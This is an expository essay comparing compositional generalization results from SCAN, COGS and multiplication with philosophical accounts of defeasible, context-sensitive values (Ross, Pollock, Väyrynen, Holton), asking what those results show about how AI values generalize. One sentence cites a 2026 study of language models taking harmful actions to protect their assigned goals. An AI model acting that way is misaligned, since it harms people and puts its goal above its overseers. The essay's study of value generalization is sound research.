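# Defeasible, context-sensitive values compared with grammatical rules: what syntax and arithmetic results say about how AI values generalize

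## The comparison between grammar and values

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output for a given input depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train the network rather than writing its rules by hand. They show it examples, measure how far each output is from the correct one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network usually gets the training examples right, but a network with enough parameters may have only memorized them. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and usually judge whether the network has learned anything that generalizes by testing it on these *held-out* examples.

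How much such a test shows depends on how the new examples differ from the old ones. *Compositional generalization* means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. To study it, Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a toy language with thirteen words and six actions. Its grammar generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left and then jump, and "walk thrice" means walk three steps. Suppose a network has seen "walk thrice", "run thrice" and "jump" on its own, but never "jump thrice". If it has learned what "thrice" does, it should produce three jumps. Someone who has just learned an invented verb, "to dax", can immediately "dax twice". The recurrent networks Lake and Baroni tested did very well on a random sample of held-out commands, but very badly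 when they had to use a word learned on its own in new combinations.

Arithmetic allows the same kind of test. A network trained on many additions can be given 47 + 38, a sum it has not seen before, in which the 7 in the units place is worth seven whatever digit is next to it. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) describes the usual design in both fields, in which the test examples differ from the training examples only in ways that would be trivial for a learner with a compositional strategy.

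The values in this comparison are those of large language models, which companies first train to continue text and then train further to behave well. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes this further training. Developers write an "alignment target", a document that lists the values they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. In preference tuning, they take pairs of responses to the same request and adjust the model's parameters to make the response closer to the wanted value more probable. They can also train the model directly on sample responses that display the value. To find out what the model has learned, Liu and colleagues give it conflicts, each of which describes a situation and two possible actions supported by different values. They follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who held that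 values are clearest when they are challenged.

A model's *learned values* are stable patterns in what a trained model favours when considerations conflict. The phrase implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, point out that evaluators commonly treat a model's pattern of choices as its values, and that these choices usually concern one act at a time. Users will bring the model situations that combine several acts, duties and risks in ways no developer tried. Whether the learned values persist in those situations looks like a question about compositional generalization, which two fields have studied for years, so their results seem an obvious place to start. The objection is that values are the wrong sort of thing to compare with what those fields study.

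### A promise and a stranger

Someone has promised to meet a friend for coffee. On the way she comes across a stranger who needs urgent help, and if she stops she will miss the appointment.

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) used nearly the same case in *The Right and the Good*. He thought one may break a trivial appointment to help accident victims. His explanation, which has shaped most later discussion, is that the promise gives her a *prima facie* duty to go, meaning that going would be her duty if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. The stranger's need gives her a *prima facie* duty to stop. Her actual duty is whichever of the two is weightier in the circumstances. From here on, *considerations* means facts that count for or against an action, such as "I promised" and "he is badly hurt." Ross observed that the promise still counts when it is outweighed. She will feel some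 compunction about leaving her friend waiting, and she ought to make it up to him.

If there were no injured stranger, but the "friend" had got the promise out of her by a threat, many people would say that she has little or no reason to turn up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* treats the absence of duress as an "enabling condition", meaning that it is not itself a reason to keep the promise, but without it the promise would not be the reason it normally is. The threat therefore cancels the reason that the promise would normally give her, whereas the stranger's need outweighs it.

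In both versions she first concluded "I promised, so I should go", and she has to withdraw that conclusion when she learns something more, although she did promise and nothing she believed earlier was false. Support that further information can remove in this way is *defeasible*. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), give an example in which the verdict reverses twice. An act seems wrong because it breaks a promise, then right because it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when it emerges that many more people died as a result. In SCAN, by contrast, the command "jump thrice" calls for three jumps, and no further information can change that.

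### The argument

The objection becomes easier to examine as a set of premises.

1. The functions that researchers test in syntax and arithmetic are strict, and each part contributes the same thing wherever it occurs.
2. Moral and prudential considerations are defeasible and context-sensitive, and a verdict comes from weighing them.
3. Success or failure on one kind of function is evidence about another only if the two share the structure on which generalization relies.

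Premise 1 makes one claim about strictness and another about parts. A rule is *strict* if its conclusion holds whenever its conditions do, whatever else is true. SCAN is strict because its designers gave each command a single correct output. The best-known statement of the claim about parts is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argued that neural networks make poor models of the mind. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by a principle of compositionality, which says that a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression in which it occurs. If "loves" meant something different in each sentence, understanding one would not help with the other.

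Ross's contrast between ethics and mathematics bears on premise 2. He noted that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area or the size of its third angle, but no act is right simply because it keeps a promise, since its rightness depends on everything about it. He thought the difference arises because nearly every act has something for it and something against it, whereas no figure or angle has two properties that tend to give it opposite results. He added that no principle takes us from the several prima facie duties to the verdict, which remains a matter of more or less probable opinion.

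But Ross accepted only part of what premise 2 now says. He thought that having made a promise *always* counts in favour of keeping it, just as a triangle with equal sides always has equal angles. He also thought that we learn moral and mathematical truths in the same way. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, finds the same with balls on a wire, and comes to see that it is in the nature of two and two to make four. Likewise, we see that keeping particular promises is prima facie right, and in time we see that this is true of any promise.

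The claim that values are context-sensitive comes from Ross's critics, the holists, who hold that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. *Moral Particularism* gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue in her vision, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. A similar point can be made about prudential considerations, which concern a person's own interests. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity discusses the particularists' leading example, in which the fact that I would enjoy something is normally a reason for me to do it, but counts against doing it if what I would enjoy is someone's humiliation.

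Premise 3 connects the other two. People expect a learner to get "jump thrice" right because "thrice" did the same thing to "walk" and "run", and the language guarantees that it does the same to "jump". Where that guarantee fails, knowing the parts helps less. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does little to help a person understand the idiom "the man kicked the bucket". *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides more abstract support with a "No Free Lunch" theorem, to the effect that compositional generalization has no general solution. If so, a learner that succeeds on one such problem does so partly because it suits that problem, and it may not suit a different one.

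In the promise example, a model might learn from training that promises favour keeping appointments and that injuries favour stopping to help. Neither lesson settles which consideration outweighs the other when they conflict, and neither covers the threat. A holist accepts that a feature that mattered in one case might matter in another, but rejects the inference that it *must*, which is the inference a SCAN test rewards.

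The argument could lead to either of two conclusions. One is that the results from syntax and arithmetic are uninformative about values. In that case, a network's failure on "jump thrice" would be no reason to fear that a model will stop being honest in an unfamiliar situation, and a perfect score would be no reassurance. Researchers would have to test values directly, without using the earlier results as evidence.

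The rival conclusion is that values do compose, but under a different formalism, meaning a different explicit system for getting from the considerations to a verdict. In the running example, that system would need measures of how much the promise and the stranger's need each matter, and a rule by which a threat cancels the promise. Researchers could keep the results on strict tasks, but would have to reinterpret them under the new system and devise other tests. Some recent work on language models already uses this language. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) applies the term "compositional generalization" to unseen conflicts between a goal and a harm, which it predicts by adding scores measured separately for each. Other work finds a looser fit. Zhang and colleagues report that a sum predicts much of how models judge a person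 who has done two things, but is not the actual rule, and *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) reports that composition across value conflicts is partial and uneven.

The choice between the two depends largely on what "the structure on which generalization relies" means in premise 3. If it means that each part contributes the same thing everywhere, then values as premise 2 describes them lack that structure, and the results are uninformative. But it could mean something looser, such as the reuse of separately learned parts under a stable method of combination, and values might have that structure even if premise 2 is entirely true.

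### Four senses of "fixed rule"

The short version of the objection is usually that grammar has fixed rules and morality does not. "Fixed" can mean at least four things here, and rules can be fixed in one sense but not in another.

A rule can be fixed in the sense that it has no exceptions. If "breaking a promise is wrong" is such a rule, then it is wrong to break a promise to meet someone for coffee, even to help a stranger who is badly hurt. *Moral Particularism* calls this the absolute conception of a moral principle, and it corresponds to a strict rule.

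A rule can instead be *context-invariant in its parts*. The same entry calls the moral version a contributory principle. For example, breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other features may count for more. Ross is the clearest example of someone who rejects exceptionless rules about what we ought to do, all things considered, but accepts invariant rules about what counts for or against an act.

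A rule can also be fixed in the sense that someone could *state it in a short list*. SCAN's rules are fixed in this sense, since a small grammar and a procedure for interpreting it cover all 20,910 commands. With promises, the list tends to grow. "Keep your promises" becomes "keep your promises unless what you promised was immoral", then "and unless you promised under duress", and according to *Moral Particularism* there is no obvious place for the additions to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) includes the position that every moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Cullity shows that whether a finite list exists is independent of whether a consideration always counts in the same direction. He cites Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz, who deny that finite, exceptionless principles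 yield our verdicts but argue against the view that considerations change direction from case to case. He also cites Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who are prepared to accept that considerations change direction but think there are such principles.

The weakest sense is that *some function computes* the verdict from the facts. Most moral philosophers accept that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect. It follows that some function maps complete descriptions of cases to verdicts. That function might be enormously long and explain nothing, and neither side in the debate counts it as a moral principle. There might also be no way to compute it. A trained model's choices do come from a function that can be computed, because the network calculates a probability for each possible continuation from its parameters and the text.

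Premise 2 is incompatible with fixed rules in the first two senses, because defeasible considerations allow exceptions and context-sensitive ones contribute differently in different contexts. The premise leaves open whether a short list exists, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith's example shows. It need not conflict with the fourth sense, because a function can take the promise, the threat and the stranger's injuries as inputs and return a different verdict for each combination.

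## What experiments on syntax and arithmetic test

One of SCAN's longer commands is "jump opposite left and walk thrice". "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "and" puts the first result before the second, so the correct output is turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. A network has to infer from examples what each word does, because it isn't given the grammar or the interpretation function that turns commands into actions.

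Lake and Baroni compared several *splits*, or ways of dividing the commands between training and testing. When they trained on a random 80 percent of the commands, their best network got 99.8 percent of the rest right, and training on about 4 percent was enough to score about 93 percent. But a randomly chosen test command is rarely very new. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" never appeared in training, but each half of it appeared there 83 times.

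In a second split, the networks trained on every command that needs up to 22 actions and were tested on the 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 percent right. Some of its errors came from ending the action sequence at the wrong point, since its score rose to 60.2 percent when the experimenters supplied the correct length.

In the split closest to "dax", training included "jump" only on its own, and the best network correctly handled 1.2 percent of the longer commands containing it. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3 percent. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the fact that the turning action also occurs in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", while the jumping action occurs only in the output of "jump". When they added 8 longer "jump" commands to training, the score on new ones rose to 38.3 percent, and with 32 it reached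 88.4 percent. The networks improved gradually as examples were added, but a network that had learned the rule should have needed no extra examples.

Networks made strange errors even when they scored well on "turn left". One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the first but not the second, so a score of 90 percent does not show that a network has learned the rule a person would use. A reply to Lake and Baroni, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

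### A held-out structure in English

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a task meant to be closer to natural language. Networks read an English sentence and write its meaning in a logical notation. For "A cat smiled", the notation records that something is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event.

In the COGS training sentences, a phrase such as "on the plate" modifies only the object of the verb, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. English speakers have no difficulty with this, and every word and phrase type is familiar from training. COGS has 21 such differences between training and test, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

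The networks, trained on COGS alone, scored 96 to 99 percent on sentences like those in training but averaged 16 to 35 percent on the kinds left out of training. They did better when the only change was a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object after it had appeared only as a subject. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes success on these easier cases as learning to fill fixed templates. Scores were at or near zero when the sentence structure was new. A network with five times as many parameters did no better overall.

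Some of that failure may have had little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical notation that strongly affect scores. A network could in principle interpret a sentence correctly and still be marked wrong for how it wrote the answer.

### Longer multiplications

Arithmetic is especially well suited to testing whether a model generalizes to longer problems, because the procedure for long numbers repeats the one for short numbers. To multiply 7 by 49, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then computes 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents such procedures as graphs in which each node is an intermediate result, with arrows leading to it from the earlier results used to compute it. Larger numbers produce deeper and wider graphs made of the same few operations.

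Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They also trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the intermediate steps did not help on the larger problems.

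They then checked each written step. Most steps were correct given their inputs, but early mistakes carried through to all later steps. There was also evidence of memorized answers. Among correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent had at least one mistake in the working.

Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that accuracy falls as problems get longer. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and no later step repairs a mistake. The chance that all *n* steps are right is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 99 percent reliability per step, that is about 90 percent for 10 steps and about 37 percent for 100. They also prove versions that allow a small chance of recovering from an error. The argument applies to anything that makes independent errors, so a system can score low on long problems even if it knows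 every rule and applies each one almost perfectly. Distinguishing such a system from one that doesn't know the rules requires the analysis of individual steps.

### What has changed since

Lake and Baroni had suggested in 2018 that networks might extract rules better if they practised on many small learning problems governed by similar rules. This training is called meta-learning because it improves the network's ability to learn the next problem. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), they reported that a standard architecture trained this way could match people in a head-to-head comparison and also improved on several of the field's benchmarks. Of the seven models they considered, only this one was both as systematic and as flexible as people. This result makes Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that such networks cannot be systematic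 hard to maintain, although the network needed training aimed at exactly this skill.

Other studies tested whether more ordinary training is enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger networks and more data are enough if the training examples cover the space of possible tasks well. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and diversity of data separately for image models and found that generalization was driven by the number of different combinations, not the amount of data. Good coverage does not require training on every task. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), training on a quarter of 64 tasks, chosen to preserve the relevant pairings of parts, gave 78.2 percent success on unseen tasks, while training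 on all 64 gave 78.6 percent overall.

The most recent experiments concern reinforcement learning, in which a model produces whole answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce a given answer piece by piece. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared the two on SCAN, COGS and two other benchmarks, using language models with seven and eight billion parameters. These are some of their scores, as percentages of answers that match exactly:

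| Model and training | SCAN, longer outputs | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 11.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama, reinforcement | 18.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen, supervised | 18.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen, reinforcement | 22.7 | 83.2 |

The gains from reinforcement learning are real but modest. The rise on COGS since 2020 is far larger, but it is hard to interpret because Kim and Linzen's networks were trained only on COGS. A model trained on a large part of the web has seen "hedgehog" in every grammatical position, so leaving some positions out of the COGS training data no longer makes them new to the model. SCAN's length split remains difficult for these two models, but they are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

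He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training models on single steps with training them on sequences of steps. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task adds more steps, such as deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps did not reliably improve performance on sequences, but training on sequences usually maintained or improved performance on single steps. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches whose results had to be merged. On these tasks, models trained on single steps performed those steps almost perfectly, but their performance on the whole task soon fell to near zero as the task grew.

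Experiments on models that operate software provide similar evidence. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a model scored 33.3 percent on one benchmark after training on 1,000 recorded runs in combined environments, compared with 12.8 percent after training on 1,000 runs in separate environments. Learning the parts does not seem to be enough for a model to learn how to combine them, even when the rules for combining them are perfectly regular.

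Training on short problems can carry over to somewhat longer ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a small model solved nearly 70 percent of five-number puzzles and about 40 percent of six-number ones, where a puzzle counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

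The 59 percent for GPT-4 is out of date. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8 percent of multiplications right, to 15 significant digits, when it could reason at length before answering. With minimal reasoning it got 14.2 percent, so most of its ability depended on working through the steps. Models still fail more often when a problem needs more steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave two frontier models symbolic problems of increasing depth. At the shallowest level, without tools, one solved all ten and the other solved six. In one comparison at greater depth, accuracy was 1 percent without tools and at least 88 percent when the model could write and run code.

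Code helps because a program applies a rule as reliably the thousandth time as the first. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained models inside a program that breaks a long task into pieces and calls the model on each. After training on short tasks, the best of these systems handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model alone improved less. The paper still describes models on their own as unreliable at compositional generalization. So current systems can often do what the 2018 and 2023 models could not, but their success depends on the coverage of their training and on how much of the combining they can do in written reasoning or code.

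### Five properties the tasks share

Models' scores have improved, but the tasks are still of the same kind. Nearly all of them share five features, and a value judgement would have to meet a quite demanding condition to have any one of these features.

The researchers know the complete target function before they begin. SCAN has an interpretation function, the meaning of a COGS sentence follows mechanically from the grammar that generated it, and multiplication has the method taught in school. The researchers can therefore label any number of new examples without asking anyone's opinion. The counterpart for values would be an agreed procedure that returned the right verdict for any case, given facts such as how badly the stranger is hurt and how much the appointment matters.

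Each multiplication problem has one correct answer, as does each command in SCAN. Countdown is a partial exception because different calculations can reach the same target, but a program can still check any of them. If values worked this way, every conflict between them would have exactly one right resolution, and the woman on her way to meet her friend could never have two acceptable options.

*Parts with constant contributions.* It is easy to confuse this with a narrower property, that the output is a sum. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) states the narrower one as

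f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_C(z_C),

where each part z contributes its own amount whatever the other parts are. A model that can only form such sums generalizes perfectly on tasks of this form, such as symbolic addition, but it cannot even fit the training examples when the effect of one part depends on another. "Thrice" adds no fixed amount, since it repeats whatever it applies to, but it performs the same operation everywhere. COGS allows a little more variation: the subject of "The dog smiled" does something, while the subject of "The cobra froze" undergoes something. Even there the verb settles the matter, and in the same way each time. The counterpart would be a promise that counted in favour of keeping it, and to the same degree, in every situation, including one in which the "friend" had extracted it by a threat.

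The rules in these experiments do not conflict. In "jump opposite left and walk thrice", "opposite left" modifies the jump and "thrice" modifies the walk, and no word calls for an action that another rules out. Kim and Linzen also left out verbs that resist a general pattern, such as "donate", so the lack of conflict is partly a design choice, and rules may conflict more often in natural grammar. In a value judgement without conflict, all the considerations would favour the same act or settle separate details of it, and the promise could never conflict with the stranger's need.

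Exact-match scoring gives an answer with one wrong symbol the same score as gibberish. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) show in *Close enough?* that this can hide how close wrong answers are. They gave five small models nearly 17,000 multiplications without tools, and accuracy ranged from 25 to 61 percent. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4 percent right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. If values were scored this way, a model that recommended helping the stranger but forgot the apology to the friend would get the same zero as one that recommended walking past.

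## How a consideration is outweighed or cancelled

No further information changes what "jump thrice" calls for in SCAN. Logicians call this kind of inference *monotonic*, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In symbols, where Γ and Δ are sets of premises and ⊢ means "entails":

if Γ ⊢ C, and Δ contains everything in Γ, then Δ ⊢ C.

Defeasible inference is nonmonotonic, meaning that adding premises can remove support for a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a conclusion follows defeasibly if it is true in nearly all the situations that fit the premises, or in the most normal of them.

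In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes deductive from defeasible reasoning by what a person has to give up when rejecting a conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deduction must also reject one of its premises. But someone who has seen only white swans and concluded that all swans are white can drop that conclusion after seeing a black swan, while still believing that every earlier swan was white.

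The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from the law. In the late 1940s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that some circumstances defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the agreement meets the standard definition of one. The promise the "friend" got by a threat is a similar case outside the law.

### What an outweighed promise leaves behind

When the woman meets the stranger, two *prima facie* duties conflict. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross held that helping in such a case is right only when the duty to help is, in the circumstances, "more of a duty", and not because helping produces more good. If he could do equal good by keeping a promise and by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise. So a promise counts for something apart from the good that keeping it produces.

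Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, calls a reason *pro tanto* if it keeps its force when something outweighs it. Ross thought promises give reasons of this kind. One of Väyrynen's examples is a promise that someone can keep only by failing to save a drowning child. If the child's danger had cancelled the promise, the rescuer would owe the promisee nothing afterwards, not even an explanation. Most people think the rescuer does owe an explanation, which is evidence that the promise still counted.

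So when the woman sees the stranger, she has to give up "I should go", but not "my promise counts in favour of going".

### Two ways to defeat a reason

Pollock distinguishes two kinds of *defeater*, his word for information that removes support for a conclusion. Suppose again that someone has seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that some are not. What Herbert says is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion is false. More generally, if P is a prima facie reason for Q, *Justification and Defeat* defines a rebutting defeater as any reason for denying Q.

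Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an *undercutting* defeater, one that attacks the step from "Herbert says so" to "it is so". Simon has given no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent man may be right by accident.

In the promise example, the stranger's need rebuts "I should go" and *overrides* the promise, while the threat undercuts the promise. The threat blocks the inference from "I promised" to "I have a reason to go". It is not in itself a reason to stay away from the café, and she might want to go there anyway.

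Both facts can lead her to miss the appointment, but they have different effects in other cases. A promise about something very important might outweigh the needs of a stranger with a sprained ankle. A promise that the threat has cancelled has no force, so even a mild wish to go for a walk would be reason enough not to turn up. She also owes the real friend an apology but owes nothing to the man who threatened her. Some facts may only weaken a promise, so cancellation can be a matter of degree.

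Pollock's examples concern belief, but other philosophers apply the same ideas to action. *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning* argues that the norms for reasoning about what to do are defeasible, like those for reasoning about what to believe. Bagnoli, in *Defeaters and Practical Knowledge*, discusses someone who promises to return a book and then discovers that it does not belong to the person who expects it back.

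Belief and action still differ in two ways. If Jones says that it is raining and the equally reliable Smith says that it is not, Pollock thinks one should believe neither of them. The woman has no such option, because she will either stop or walk on. An outweighed reason for action can also leave someone owed an apology, while a misleading reason for belief does not.

### When a defeater is itself defeated

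Simon's remark also restores the original conclusion, an effect called *reinstatement*. Nothing counts against his argument, so it stands and defeats Herbert's. Nothing then counts against the argument from the white swans, so "all swans are white" is again a reasonable conclusion.

Suppose a woman who has promised to be at a café passes an injured stranger. His need for help outweighs her promise, so she should stop. But if a doctor is already treating him and asks passers-by to keep clear, his injury no longer gives her a reason to stop, even though he is just as badly hurt, and she should go to the café. If the doctor then asks for help, she should stay.

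An undercutting defeater can also fail. In an earlier article, *Moral Generalism*, Väyrynen (2006) suggests that a coerced promise may have some moral weight where the coercion is just. A court might threaten a violent man with prison unless he promises to stay away from his victim, and few people would say the threat frees him from the promise.

### What defeasibility is not

Defeasibility is different from vagueness. Hart's best-known example is the rule "No vehicles in the park". Whether a jeep placed there as a war memorial counts as a vehicle depends on how far the word "vehicle" extends. An ambulance on an emergency call is certainly a vehicle, so if it may drive in, the rule has met an exception rather than a borderline case. Likewise, nobody doubts that the woman made a promise.

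A defeasible rule can be true even when it doesn't usually hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes that "birds fly" could be true even if a freak accident had left only flightless birds alive. Similarly, in a town where people extorted most promises, a freely given promise would still count. High probability is also not enough to justify a defeasible conclusion. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose, but concluding that every ticket will lose contradicts the fact that one must win. Pollock's solution is to conclude only that each ticket is very unlikely to win, not that it will lose.

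Ignorance of the facts is a separate issue. Someone who has heard only "jump" may expect one jump and change her mind when she hears "thrice", but only because she had heard half the command. People do often reason defeasibly because they lack information. Pollock's example is a white wall that looks grey in dim light. But even if the woman knew about the promise and the stranger from the start, the promise would still support going without settling whether she should go.

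A defeasible rule is most similar to a strict rule with a long list of exceptions. To apply the strict rule, someone must check the whole list before concluding anything, but if the list is complete, nothing learned later can overturn the conclusion. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion until a defeater turns up, and it allows for defeaters that nobody has thought of.

### The objection that the conditions are only hidden

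One can object that this last difference is superficial. If "I promised" is sometimes no reason to act, then the real reason must be longer, such as "I promised freely, to do something permissible", and this longer reason always counts. If we add "and nothing more urgent came up", the verdict always follows too. On this view, every defeasible principle is a strict principle with unstated conditions.

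One objection to listing the exceptions in the principle is that nobody can state them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes this point about laws of nature that admit exceptions. We know there are exceptional cases we have not met and may not be able to imagine, so a strict version of such a law would claim more than we know. Väyrynen adds that replacing the list with a general caveat such as "provided that conditions are suitable" does not help, because the caveat does not specify which conditions are suitable.

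The objector can answer that a complete list might exist even if nobody can write it down. Three other replies are more developed and try to explain how a principle can function without a list.

Lance and Little (2004), in *Defeasibility and the Normative Grasp of Context*, defend generalizations that have many exceptions but still explain things. They describe what happens under *privileged conditions*, which need not be common. Fish eggs normally turn into fish, although the vast majority never do. The privileged conditions also help explain the exceptions. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, lying to other players is not wrong. To understand why, one has to know that the players agreed to those rules against a background in which lying is normally wrong.

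Väyrynen's *hedged principles* refer to whatever explains why a consideration counts. He leaves open what that is for promises. It might be that keeping them sustains a useful institution, or that it respects expectations one has created. He calls this the "designated relation", and his general formula is roughly:

Necessarily, anything that is F is M because it is F, provided that it stands in the designated relation for F and M.

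For promises, F is "an act one has promised to do" and M is "right, as far as that goes". In his example, Mark subtly manipulates Hannah into promising never to speak badly of him, however he treats her. Keeping that promise would not support a useful institution, since it would let people exploit promising to create obligations for their victims. Nor do the expectations she created mean that she owes it to Mark to keep it. The same explanation covers why promises normally count and why this one doesn't, without needing a list of exceptions that includes manipulation.

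Holton, in his half of Cullity and Holton, keeps ordinary deductive logic and adds a premise. Applied to the promise, his argument runs:

1. She promised to go.
2. If she promised to do something, and that's it, she should do it.
3. That's it.
4. So she should go.

"That's it" means that no true moral principle, together with further true facts, *supersedes* this argument by covering the case in more detail and giving an incompatible verdict. When the stranger appears, the argument remains valid, but its third premise is false. Deduction stays monotonic, and the uncertainty is about whether the third premise is true. Holton accepts that we can never be certain of that premise if there are infinitely many principles and facts, and that his principles are better for justifying a verdict than for finding one.

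Holton's proposal has a technical difficulty, which he credits to the philosopher Timothy Williamson. One absurd principle is that if someone promised to do something, and that's it, she should break the promise. Refuting it requires a case where "that's it" is true and she should keep the promise. But adding an idle condition, such as "and grass is green", to the correct principle always produces a more detailed argument that supersedes the absurd one. "That's it" is then never true of the absurd argument, so no case refutes the principle. Holton replies that a principle with an idle condition is not a genuine moral principle, though he admits that the details are not obvious.

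The objector has a point about logical form, since Holton's argument is strictly valid and Väyrynen's formula begins with "necessarily". But the rule about promises is still unlike the rule for "thrice". Applying Holton's rule requires judging that nothing else relevant is true, and applying Väyrynen's requires knowing why promises matter, whereas SCAN's rules can be applied without either.

### Are some reasons switched on by default?

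Some philosophers think that almost anything can be a reason in the right context. On their view, the colour of a shoelace could count for or against an act, and pain can sometimes fail to count, so they must also explain why pain is more important than shoelaces. Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of moral principles, answers that *default reasons* "arrive switched on", though circumstances can switch them off, while non-default reasons need something to switch them on.

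In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) argue that this distinction fails as a claim about the reasons themselves. On Dancy's account, a default reason needs no enabling condition. But every reason needs at least one, because nobody has a reason to do what she cannot do. McKeever and Ridge therefore set aside the conditions that every reason needs and ask whether default reasons need any others.

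They imagine that pain counts against an act unless it is part of some excellence, such as an athletic achievement, or part of a deserved punishment. One could call these two facts defeaters, or one could equally call their absence an enabling condition. If the two descriptions are equivalent, any reason that a defeater can cancel also needs an enabling condition, and the only default reasons are those that never vary.

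They also consider a version based on Lance and Little's work, in which the exceptional case makes sense only to someone who understands the normal one. This seems right for punishment, since understanding it requires knowing that pain is normally something to avoid. But it does not pick out all the important reasons, because a puritan who thinks pleasure never counts in favour of anything can still see why sadistic pleasure counts against an act.

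McKeever and Ridge accept default reasons only in a pragmatic sense, as reasons that people take for granted in conversation unless someone tells a special story. What people take for granted depends on their surroundings. They imagine rational creatures with hard shells, whose pain comes almost entirely from athletic effort. These creatures would probably not treat pain as a default reason against anything.

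Cullity's half of the paper with Holton suggests a way to resist the argument about enabling conditions. He defends *presumptive reasons*, which count unless something undermines them, and he thinks that whether an explanation is good depends on what is normal. If the trees near a vineyard never flower before the harvest, their failure to flower this year does not explain why birds ate the grapes, even if flowers would have kept the birds away. Similarly, the absence of a threat need not help explain why an ordinary promise counts. But this reply makes the distinction depend on what is normal, which brings it close to the pragmatic version.

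### What a learner would need to see

Suppose a learner sees only cases in which people promised freely and nothing urgent came up, and in every case the right thing was to keep the promise. These cases fit a strict rule and a defeasible one equally well. If there are *n* other facts, all absent from these cases, and each might or might not defeat a promise by itself, then 2ⁿ different rules agree with everything the learner has seen, which is 1,024 rules for ten such facts.

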